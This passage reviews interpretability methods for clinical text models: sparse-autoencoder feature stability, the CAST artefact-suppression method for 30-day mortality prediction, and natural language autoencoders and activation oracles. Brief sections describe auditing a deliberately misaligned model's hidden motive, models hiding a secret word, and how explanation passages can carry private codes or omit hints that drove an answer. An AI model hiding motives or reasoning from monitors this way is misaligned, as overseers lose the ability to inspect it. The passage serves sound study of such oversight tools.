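At layer 0, nearly half of the features respond to a single code and hardly need a description. By layer 6, the average feature responds to about 30 codes and does need one, but it is also less likely to reappear after retraining.

Layer-6 feature 2187, from a dictionary trained on MIMIC-IV, responds to high troponin, a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. It was the strongest single predictor of death. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating such features as illustrations and not as robust biomarkers, though a doctor could easily read this one as a sign of a very sick patient.

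They also tested whether the model uses particular features. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and FlatASCEND's simulated patient records reproduce this. The researchers ablated or weakened features for high INR to see whether the link weakened. To keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the result, they added only the effect of the edit:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + W_{dec}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

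If no feature changes, **h** stays unchanged. This cut the noise about 86-fold and would be useful for experiments on text models too. But the chosen features' effects always fell within the range produced by random sets of features. The results in this case don't establish that the features are stable or that the model uses them.

Sainsbury and colleagues compare their 21% with the 30% that *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports for Llama 3 8B, and suggest that their model's small size explains the difference. This is doubtful, because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries for smaller models tended to share more features between runs, and two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. The figure is more likely lower because Sainsbury and colleagues required a match across three runs instead of two. Short training may also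 have contributed, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with longer training.

A good description does not show that a feature will recur when the dictionary is retrained. One Pythia latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest counterpart in a second dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was described as responding to single characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

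### Why several dictionaries can fit equally well

Two dictionaries can both be right. Suppose, for example, that three numbers in the activation represent high troponin, a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. Dictionary A has one latent for each, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dictionary B uses the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both receive the activation (2, 2, 1).

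| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent strengths | 2, 2, 1 | 2.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths, which training penalises | 5 | 5 |
| Closest match in the other dictionary (cosine) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If all activations were like this one, training would favor neither dictionary, and the random starting weights would determine which one it produced. "High troponin" would accurately describe A's first latent. B's first latent would need a different description, such as "high troponin and white cells without electrolyte replacement", which would be just as accurate. A study with a threshold of 0.7 would report that none of the features recurred, although the two dictionaries cover exactly the same space.

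Some patients' activations distinguish the two dictionaries. If only troponin is high, the activation is (1, 0, 0), which dictionary A reconstructs perfectly and B reconstructs with a squared error of 0.11. Patterns that often occur alone should therefore recur across training runs, but patterns that nearly always occur together may not.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this account in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time. In artificial data with known patterns, those with independent directions almost always recurred, while those confined to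 a shared plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

The unstable features also contributed less to the model's predictions, which barely changed even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features more often referred to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This is reassuring, but the unstable features were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, and one of them could represent a rare diagnosis.

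Gerasimov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of those features could still get high detection scores, but hardly any of the features were stable. Retraining can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't, and it can also help fix it. The researchers pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Nobody in these studies has tried this on hospital notes.

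How much the choice of dictionary matters depends on its role. In Bouchacourt and Brison's system, the dictionary is part of the search engine, so its features determine the ranking. The dictionaries for Gemma and FlatASCEND were added afterwards, and each is one of several possible ways to divide up its model's activations. An auditor who records that feature 2187 indicates heart damage should also keep a copy of that dictionary, because feature 2187 will probably refer to something else after retraining.

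## Removing note artefacts from a mortality model

In the systems described so far, a wrong description misleads the reader but does not change the model. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use descriptions to choose which latents a model may rely on. In their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), a language model describes each latent of a clinical text model and marks the ones that respond to artefacts such as formatting. CAST subtracts the marked latents from the activations and trains the model to predict deaths without them. A wrong description can therefore make CAST remove medical evidence or keep an artefact mislabelled as medical.

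### Why templates mislead a model

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that accompanies the outcome in its training data but has no medical connection to that outcome. For example, if a hospital's cancer ward starts every discharge summary with a row of dashes, the model may learn to predict death from the dashes. Its predictions would then fail if the ward changed its template, or at a hospital that uses a different one.

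Writing style can have the same effect. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) note that hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff, so a model may recognise the author instead of the illness. They had a language model rewrite each note in other authors' styles, so that style no longer predicted the diagnosis. But style and medical content are hard to separate. If one doctor mostly treats high blood pressure and always records the readings, a rewrite in that doctor's style may add readings that nobody took. Feder and colleagues therefore also gave the language model other data from the patient's record.

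A simpler remedy is to delete the text that causes the artefacts. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that shortened notes substantially with only small changes in how well models predicted outcomes. The paper leaves open whether models trained on the shortened notes would do better at other hospitals.

CAST edits activations instead of text. In principle, this can catch artefacts that are hard to find by searching for particular characters, and the remaining latents can then help explain each prediction.

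### How CAST chooses what to suppress

Mu and Chen used two networks that others had already trained on MIMIC notes. ClinicalBERT reads up to 512 tokens at a time and Clinical-Longformer up to 4,096, so they split longer notes into overlapping chunks. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on 200,000 MIMIC notes, in TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK versions. (BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens instead of to each token.)

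For each latent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, receives the ten excerpts with the strongest activations. It writes a one- or two-sentence description, picks one of seven categories (including "clinical", "formatting artifact" and "de-identification artifact"), and labels the latent as related to mortality or not. It labelled 71–80% of latents as related, depending on the network and autoencoder, perhaps because the prompt explains that the model being studied predicts deaths.

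Gemini also supplies five medical search terms. A program looks them up in the ICD-10 database, and Gemini may assign only codes that the search returned. This prevents Gemini from inventing codes but not from choosing wrong ones. The prompt instructs Gemini to supply medical terms even when a latent responds to formatting, taking them from whatever medical context the excerpts contain. Gemini could therefore assign a disease code to a latent for line breaks in medication lists.

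Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times. CAST suppresses a latent only if it is labelled a formatting or de-identification artefact in all three runs and mortality-related in none. Agreement between runs, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75–0.81 for artefacts and 0.71–0.75 for mortality. Only about half of the latents labelled an artefact in at least one run met both conditions. For the TopK autoencoder at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, the agreement figures imply that CAST suppressed roughly 8% of the latents.

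The published examples of suppressed latents include latents that respond to line breaks, semicolons, ticked boxes and placeholders for names and dates. Another responds to phrases that refer the reader elsewhere, such as "unchanged from admission except as noted", which may contain information about the patient's condition.

The placeholder latents show a mismatch between the autoencoder's training text and the text of the main task. All three published examples respond to bracketed placeholders with asterisks, the style of MIMIC-III, which supplied 120,000 of the training notes. The main task uses MIMIC-IV, whose placeholders are underscores, so suppressing these three latents should change few of the task's predictions. No published example responds to underscores, which Miok and colleagues found among the top tokens for their length-of-stay model.

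### Subtracting the suppressed latents

CAST inserts the autoencoder after one layer of the network. For every token *t*, it subtracts the contribution of each latent in the suppressed set *S*:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \mathbf{h}_t - \sum_{j \in S} z_{t,j}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here **h**ₜ is the original activation, *z*ₜ,ⱼ is the strength of latent *j* and **d**ⱼ is its decoder direction. If the activation is (3, 2) and the only suppressed latent has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), the edited activation is (1.8, 0.4). Anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the activation, as in Sainsbury and colleagues' edit. Mu and Chen then freeze the layers before the edit and train the later ones to predict deaths from the edited activations.

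Some information about an artefact can remain after the subtraction. The frozen layers have already mixed information between tokens, so the activations for a word near a template heading may still contain information about the heading. One pattern may also be split across several latents, only some of which are labelled as related to it. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* describes this kind of splitting in models of medical images. Researchers could check for remaining information by training a probe to recognise the template from the edited activations, but Mu and Chen do not report doing so.

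### Predicting death within 30 days

The task is to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The dataset has 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients, with about 1,830 deaths. It excludes patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. According to *CLSGen* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the labels include Massachusetts death certificates, and the test set has 7,568 notes. About 270 of the test notes belong to patients who died.

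The table gives the AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning, for fine-tuning after deleting the artefacts from the text, and for CAST with two kinds of autoencoder.

| Network and layer | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 4 | 0.842 | Not reported | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
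| Clinical-Longformer, 4 | 0.846 | Not reported | 0.857 | 0.848 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |

CAST does better than fine-tuning in nine of twelve comparisons. The largest gain is for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, where AUROC rises from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text instead raises it to 0.855, so nearly all of this gain is available without an autoencoder. In the other three settings where Mu and Chen tried deletion, it lowered the AUROC slightly, and CAST did better. Mu and Chen do not specify exactly which text they deleted, so it is hard to tell why the results vary so much.

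The choice of layer and the choice of model each matter about as much as CAST does. Mu and Chen train only the layers above the chosen one, so the fine-tuning results differ by layer. For ClinicalBERT, the choice of layer alone changes the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.842. Clinical-Longformer with ordinary fine-tuning at layer 11 also beats every version of ClinicalBERT in the table.

Mu and Chen tested the layer 8 and 11 results with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test set, with replacement, and compared CAST and fine-tuning on each.

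| Measure | CAST significantly better (of 8 comparisons) |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 4 |
| F1, patients flagged above a probability of 0.5 | 5 |
| F1, threshold chosen on separate validation data | 0 |
| PR-AUC (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0 |

Much of CAST's F1 advantage at the fixed threshold seems to come from a shift in the probabilities, since it disappears once each model has a suitable threshold chosen for it. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, CAST raises F1 from 0.260 to 0.296 at the fixed threshold, but only from 0.294 to 0.300 at the chosen thresholds. In the one-sided tests, the AUROC p-value for Clinical-Longformer at layer 11 with the Matryoshka autoencoder was 0.998, which is strong evidence that CAST was worse.

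The bootstrap measures only the variation due to which patients are in the test set. Every model comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed could also change the AUROC. Mu and Chen also did not test CAST against deletion. The gap of 0.003 at ClinicalBERT's layer 11 is too small to mean much with about 270 deaths.

They also report better calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities are closer to actual death rates. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). CAST's best score was 0.051, compared with 0.082 for the matching fine-tuned model. However, giving every patient the average risk of 3.6% would score better, at about 0.035. Training weights each death about 27 times as heavily as a survival, which probably makes all these models predict risks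 that are far too high.

### Whether removing artefacts caused the gain

To check that the gain came specifically from removing artefacts, Mu and Chen compared blocking artefact latents with blocking an equal number of mortality-related latents at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT. Blocking the artefact latents raised F1 and PR-AUC above ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking the mortality-related latents lowered both.

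This is good evidence that the labels separate more useful latents from less useful ones, but weaker evidence that the individual labels are right. Gemini called 79% of the TopK latents at this layer mortality-related, so a random selection would consist mostly of them, and the experiment did not include one for comparison. The two groups had the same number of latents but may have differed in how often or how strongly those latents were active.

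A method can also improve predictions even when many of its labels are wrong. *Less is Enough* (2026) tested this in a different system, which uses a language model's labels for SAE features to generate training data for detecting toxic text. Randomly reversing 20% of the relevance labels lowered the PR-AUC by at most about four points, and the system still beat all the alternatives. CAST's labels could contain a similar share of errors without a visible drop in performance.

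CAST is meant to keep a model reliable when documentation changes, but no experiment tests this at another hospital. Mu and Chen applied the trained models to 42,548 MIMIC-III notes, which come from the same hospital but date from earlier years and use different templates. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, CAST with TopK raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.842. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 8, all three versions of CAST lowered it, from 0.850 to 0.843–0.847. The autoencoders had also trained on MIMIC-III text, and Mu and Chen call this a second evaluation set, not a test of distribution shift.

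### How much each latent contributed

CAST also estimates how much each latent contributed to a prediction. In the readmission model, whose output was a weighted sum of **h**, ablating a latent changed the sum by its strength times **w**·**d**. Here several layers may follow the autoencoder, so CAST replaces the fixed weights **w** with a gradient, which gives the slope of the output at the current activation:

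$$A_j(x) = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\big(\nabla_t s(x)\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

The logistic function turns the model's output *s*(*x*) into a probability of death for note *x*. Suppose a latent has strength 2 at one token and 1 at another, and the slopes along its direction are 0.06 and 0.03. Its attribution is 2 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.15, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.16. A negative attribution lowers the odds.

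The formula assumes that the slope stays constant as the latent is removed. Exact ablation avoids this assumption but requires a separate run of the later layers for every latent. The formula needs one forward and one backward pass for all of them. Mu and Chen processed the whole test set in about six minutes.

They checked the formula against exact ablation on 30 notes, using about 180 of the most active or influential latents in each. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.976, so the formula ranks the latents in almost the same order as ablation does. Its estimates of effect size were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38. The check excluded notes with a predicted probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, so it does not cover the model's most confident predictions.

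This check gives stronger evidence that the model uses the latent than most studies of clinical features offer. However, it tests only the latent's effect. The audit shows the attribution beside a name for the latent, and that name may be wrong.

### Checking the names against the excerpts

The paper's main text lists the latents with the largest average attributions in ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Those that raise the predicted risk of death correspond to palliative care, exacerbation (sudden worsening) of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), metastatic disease and acute kidney failure, which Mu and Chen call clinically plausible. The appendix gives a longer list, with Gemini's description and one excerpt for each latent, and that list looks much less orderly.

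| Latent | Gemini's description, shortened | Excerpt | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4415 | Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "abd : soft, nt, nd, normal" | +0.21 |
| 6730 | Worsening or new symptoms | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage" | +0.15 |
| 3294 | Improvement in a condition | "area on buttocks has improved since admission" | +0.09 |
| 6567 | Walks independently | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" | −0.19 |
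| 1645 | Presence or absence of major surgery | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" | −0.12 |

Latent 6730 appears in the main text as "COPD exacerbation", but neither its description nor its excerpt mentions the lungs. The excerpt reads like hospital discharge instructions for surgery patients. A patient leaflet from Ascension, a US hospital group, lists a temperature over 101.5 degrees and foul-smelling wound drainage among its warning signs. Allina Health's *When to call your doctor* lists fever, increased pain and increased drainage.

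The name "COPD exacerbation" probably came from the code search. Gemini assigned latent 6730 the codes J44.1 and G70.01. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, lists these in its *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* as COPD "with (acute) exacerbation" and myasthenia gravis "with (acute) exacerbation". Myasthenia gravis weakens the muscles and has little in common with COPD. The most likely link is the word "exacerbation", which a search for terms about worsening symptoms would find in both titles. The main text then dropped myasthenia gravis and named the latent after the COPD code. The code search, a safeguard against invented codes, thus replaced a vague but reasonable description with a specific one that is probably false.

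If latent 6730 responds to standard discharge instructions, it is the kind of template feature that CAST should suppress. One excerpt isn't enough to tell, since the other nine may describe patients whose illness was getting worse. Researchers could paste the instructions into notes of patients without lung disease and see whether the latent activates. They could also check how many of the notes that activate it have a COPD code in the hospital's records.

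The "soft abdomen" latent has a different problem. Its description fits its excerpt, in which "nt" and "nd" stand for non-tender and non-distended. These are normal findings, and *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* includes the same phrase among the normal results in its sample discharge summary. Yet the latent raises the predicted risk more than any latent in the main text's list, which omits it but includes acute kidney failure at +0.02. Perhaps staff record fuller examinations for sicker patients, in which case the latent would reflect how much they wrote. A doctor would not accept a normal abdomen as a reason to expect death, nor an improving condition, which is how latent 3294 is described.

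The soft abdomen latent has the code R19.1, which contradicts its description because it means "abnormal bowel sounds" (Unbound Medicine, *R19.1*, 2026). The latent for walking independently has the code for immobility syndrome (M62.3, Skyscape), and two latents for "intact" mental or bodily functions have the code for altered mental status (R41.82, CMS). ICD-10 mostly classifies diseases and problems, so a search for a normal finding tends to return its opposite. CAST's audit trail is meant to show these codes beside the risk score to clinicians, who could wrongly conclude that a patient who walks unaided is immobile.

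Latents 1645 and 6567 both seem to respond to the hospital's template. The excerpt for latent 1645 is a heading that ends before showing whether the patient had surgery. Gemini described it as medical information, so CAST kept it. "Activity status : ambulatory - independent" also looks like a standard field, and it appears word for word in the excerpts for the three latents in the appendix that lower the risk most. This field is sound evidence, since patients who can walk unaided are generally less likely to die soon. But a model that depends on it could lose that evidence at a hospital that records mobility with different wording.

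The two lists also differ on latent 7211, which responds to mobility. It is in the TopK autoencoder with an attribution of −0.20 in the main text, but in the BatchTopK autoencoder with −0.26 in the appendix. A latent's number identifies it only within one autoencoder, so an auditor would not know which latent to inspect.

### Why three matching answers can all be wrong

The three labelling runs use the same model, prompt and ten excerpts, so checking whether they agree filters out random errors but not shared ones. If each run mislabelled 10% of latents at random, all three would mislabel a given latent only 0.1% of the time. But if the excerpts are misleading, for example because they end before the answer to a heading, all three runs will tend to make the same mistake.

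Shared errors are common in language models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method that uses disagreement among answers to detect errors had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent errors.

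Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A labeller from another company would therefore be a better check on Gemini than two more runs of Gemini, although the same ten excerpts could still mislead it.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models for a different kind of consistency, measuring how often the models judged that their own output had the property they had been asked to produce. The more consistent models were also more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

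CAST's rule also guards mainly against removing a medical latent. It makes the opposite mistake more likely, because an artefact stays in the model if it is labelled medical in even one run. The rule applies only to suppression and does not check the descriptions of the remaining latents, which are the ones a doctor would read.

Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians have not validated the labels and that such validation would be stronger evidence than agreement between runs. They warn that artefact latents may carry valid clinical information or differ between demographic groups. They call for experts to review the suppressed latents and for separate tests on patient subgroups. They describe CAST as a research tool that is not ready for clinical use.

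Mu and Chen's attribution scores would make an expert review practical, since clinicians could examine the few hundred most influential latents instead of all 8,192. The review might have to start again whenever someone retrained the autoencoder, because most of the features that Sainsbury and colleagues studied did not recur after retraining. Mu and Chen did not test for recurrence, but latents for mobility appeared in all three types of autoencoder at layer 11, so at least that pattern may be stable.

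## Writing text directly from a model's activations

CAST relies on descriptions of individual latents in a dictionary, which must be trained first. A natural language autoencoder writes a passage about the whole activation at one token, without needing a dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, introduced the method in May 2026.

Such a passage explains one activation rather than a reusable feature. In the note about the breathless patient, the activation at "furosemide" would get one passage and the activation at the full stop another. A judge can test a latent's description on new excerpts but can't test these passages that way. The test is instead whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the passage. No published study appears to have applied this method, or the related activation oracles described below, to a clinical text model.

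### From an activation to a passage and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models, both adapted from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads those paragraphs and outputs an activation. Training minimises the difference between the two activations:

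$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here **h** is the original activation scaled to length one, *z* is a passage from the verbalizer *AV*, and *AR*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report explained variance, the measure that O'Neill and colleagues used for their medical dictionaries.

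This loss doesn't require the text to be readable English. When the researchers started training from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. Some early runs also produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text that breaks off at a random point and summarizes what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, so its passages start out as imitations of Claude's guesses. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the two models together typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

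After the warm start comes reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several passages for the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. If three passages have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes passages like the first more likely and those like the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same passages by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the warm start. The trained autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

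The method takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining the activations at every token of a 2,000-token discharge summary would take about a million tokens.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a user's question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions concern a model's hidden instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others ask for a yes or no about the input text, or for the words just before or after the activation. Training uses no reconstructor, so it depends on questions that researchers can already answer.

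The oracles could report information that was absent from the input. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals.

If a hospital asks an oracle, "Does the model treat this patient as having heart failure?", the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles invented explanations around such cues. An oracle can also recover the surrounding words from the activation and answer from those, in which case its answer reveals no more than the note does.

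*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) used training questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text alone and fed the oracle activations from several layers. The oracle's answers became more specific, but it still often invented details. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but just 19.4% of the items met that threshold. Like CAST's three labelling runs, this filter can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

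### What the passages get right

Passages from natural language autoencoders carry information about their activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge that saw only the passage answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy. It picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

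A language model that read the source text could probably score as well, so these scores don't show that the passages reveal anything new. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that a small model, Qwen3-8B, represents but can't report well, such as the native language of an essay's writer and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from passages about its own activations than from the text.

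Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen, was far more accurate when both read the text. A hospital that wants facts about a patient should therefore have a strong model read the note. The passages are useful mainly for questions about the clinical model itself.

Editing a passage can provide causal evidence. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the passage written from its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this steered the model to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

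In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the passages and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence because the model didn't just repeat a word from the edit.

The passages can also help with audits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, describes a test in which an AI auditor looked for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the motive 12–15% of the time with the passages and less than 3% without them.

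### False claims that training does not remove

The same passages contain many false statements. One passage about the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Anthropic therefore reads the passages for themes instead of single claims and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Reading for themes would be a problem in medicine, where details such as the drug, the dose and the word "no" are important.

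Lek and colleagues had a language model split the passages into claims and compare each one with the source text. For the four released autoencoders, 76–93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. This includes claims that the source neither confirms nor rules out, so the share that is definitely false is lower.

The studies differ on how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, the rate of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Neither found the decline one would expect if better reconstruction required truer statements.

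*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers started training an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions instead of Claude's best guesses. It made only about a tenth as many plausible claims as a normal autoencoder but rebuilt activations nearly as well, so a user comparing their reconstruction scores would hardly notice the difference.

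### A wrong drug in a well-rebuilt activation

For example, a note might include the sentence "New atrial fibrillation, started on apixaban." Apixaban is a blood thinner like warfarin, but patients on it generally do not need regular INR tests.

Suppose the activation at the end of the sentence has three numbers. The first represents heart rhythm disorders and the second blood thinners. The third is positive for apixaban and negative for warfarin. The activation is (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), and always predicting the average activation would give a squared error of 0.80. The last column of the table is 1 − (the passage's error / 0.80).

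| Passage | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atrial fibrillation, newly treated with apixaban" | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Atrial fibrillation, newly treated with warfarin" | (0.70, 0.70, −0.14) | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| "The patient takes apixaban" | (0.40, 0.90, 0.14) | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The second passage names the wrong drug but still explains 90% of the variance. The third is entirely true but scores lower because it omits the diagnosis. Given only these two passages, reinforcement learning would favour the one with the wrong drug.

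The first passage scores highest, so training puts some pressure on the verbalizer to name the right drug. That pressure disappears if the verbalizer confuses the two drugs about half the time, because the reconstructor then does best by ignoring the name and setting the third number to zero. As a result, the first two passages both have an error of about 0.02.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a similar insensitivity in the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, and reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The test misses some real effects, so the true share is probably higher. Reconstruction remained accurate after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist. Simple probes also recovered specific facts from the activations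 much less accurately than the gist. The verbalizer may therefore often supply details that the activation does not contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims by deleting them. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy. Deleting a false claim also hurt more if the claim was related to the text. This fits the example, in which "warfarin" is wrong but still helps to rebuild the activation because it indicates a blood thinner.

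Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that the text names the right drug, as Denamganaï proves with an argument about relabelling. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "warfarin" and "apixaban" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations and their scores stay the same, but a reader who takes the words at face value gets the wrong drug every time.

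Dingeto found similar private codes in small autoencoders trained on synthetic text, where false wording helped the reconstructor in all five standard runs. With full-sized autoencoders, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase the passages or translate them into French with only a small loss in reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

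The note shows that the patient takes apixaban, but not whether the clinical model confused the two drugs or the verbalizer introduced the error. To find out, researchers could train a probe on the model's activations to tell the drugs apart. They could also swap the drugs in the note and see whether the predicted risk changes, though an unchanged risk might only mean that the prediction doesn't depend on which drug the patient takes.

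### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A passage could describe the note perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a passage that identifies it without explaining what it does.

In one example, a passage describes an activation that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If the explanation were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. For the apixaban note, a passage might correctly mention a blood thinner and add that the model treats it as a sign of frailty. That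 second claim can't be confirmed from the note, and reconstruction doesn't test it.

An obvious objection is that editing the passages changed what the model wrote in the steering experiments. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows a causal link between the activation and the behaviour, not that the passage correctly describes the activation's role. In the reward experiment, the activation could represent a belief about the reward or only the task instructions, and the same edit would affect either one.

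Their reply still allows more specific tests. If the clinical model treats a blood thinner as a sign of frailty, mentioning one should raise the predicted risk less when the note already describes the patient as frail. Researchers could check this by editing notes, without relying on the reconstructor.

Denamganaï used conversations with two open models to measure how well passages distinguish true accounts from similar false ones. On the scoring scale, 0% matched the result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect result. For Qwen2.5 7B, methods that read the passages, or the activations through the reconstructor, scored 58–74% when the task was only to identify which conversation an account described.

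The results were much worse when the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed, like replacing apixaban with warfarin. A language-model judge that read the passages closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The judge closed 92–100% when given the conversation itself, and 19% when given an activation oracle's answers instead of the passages.

Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the passages never mentioned the hint. An auditor would face a similar problem when trying to learn whether a cardiology consultation had raised a readmission model's predicted risk.

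### Training for fewer false claims

Bazzani and Mossing made the passages' claims substantially more accurate by adding an accuracy reward for the last 50 rounds of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each passage with the source text and several possible continuations, and scored it higher for specific true claims and lower for false ones. The only clear drawback was that the passages became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

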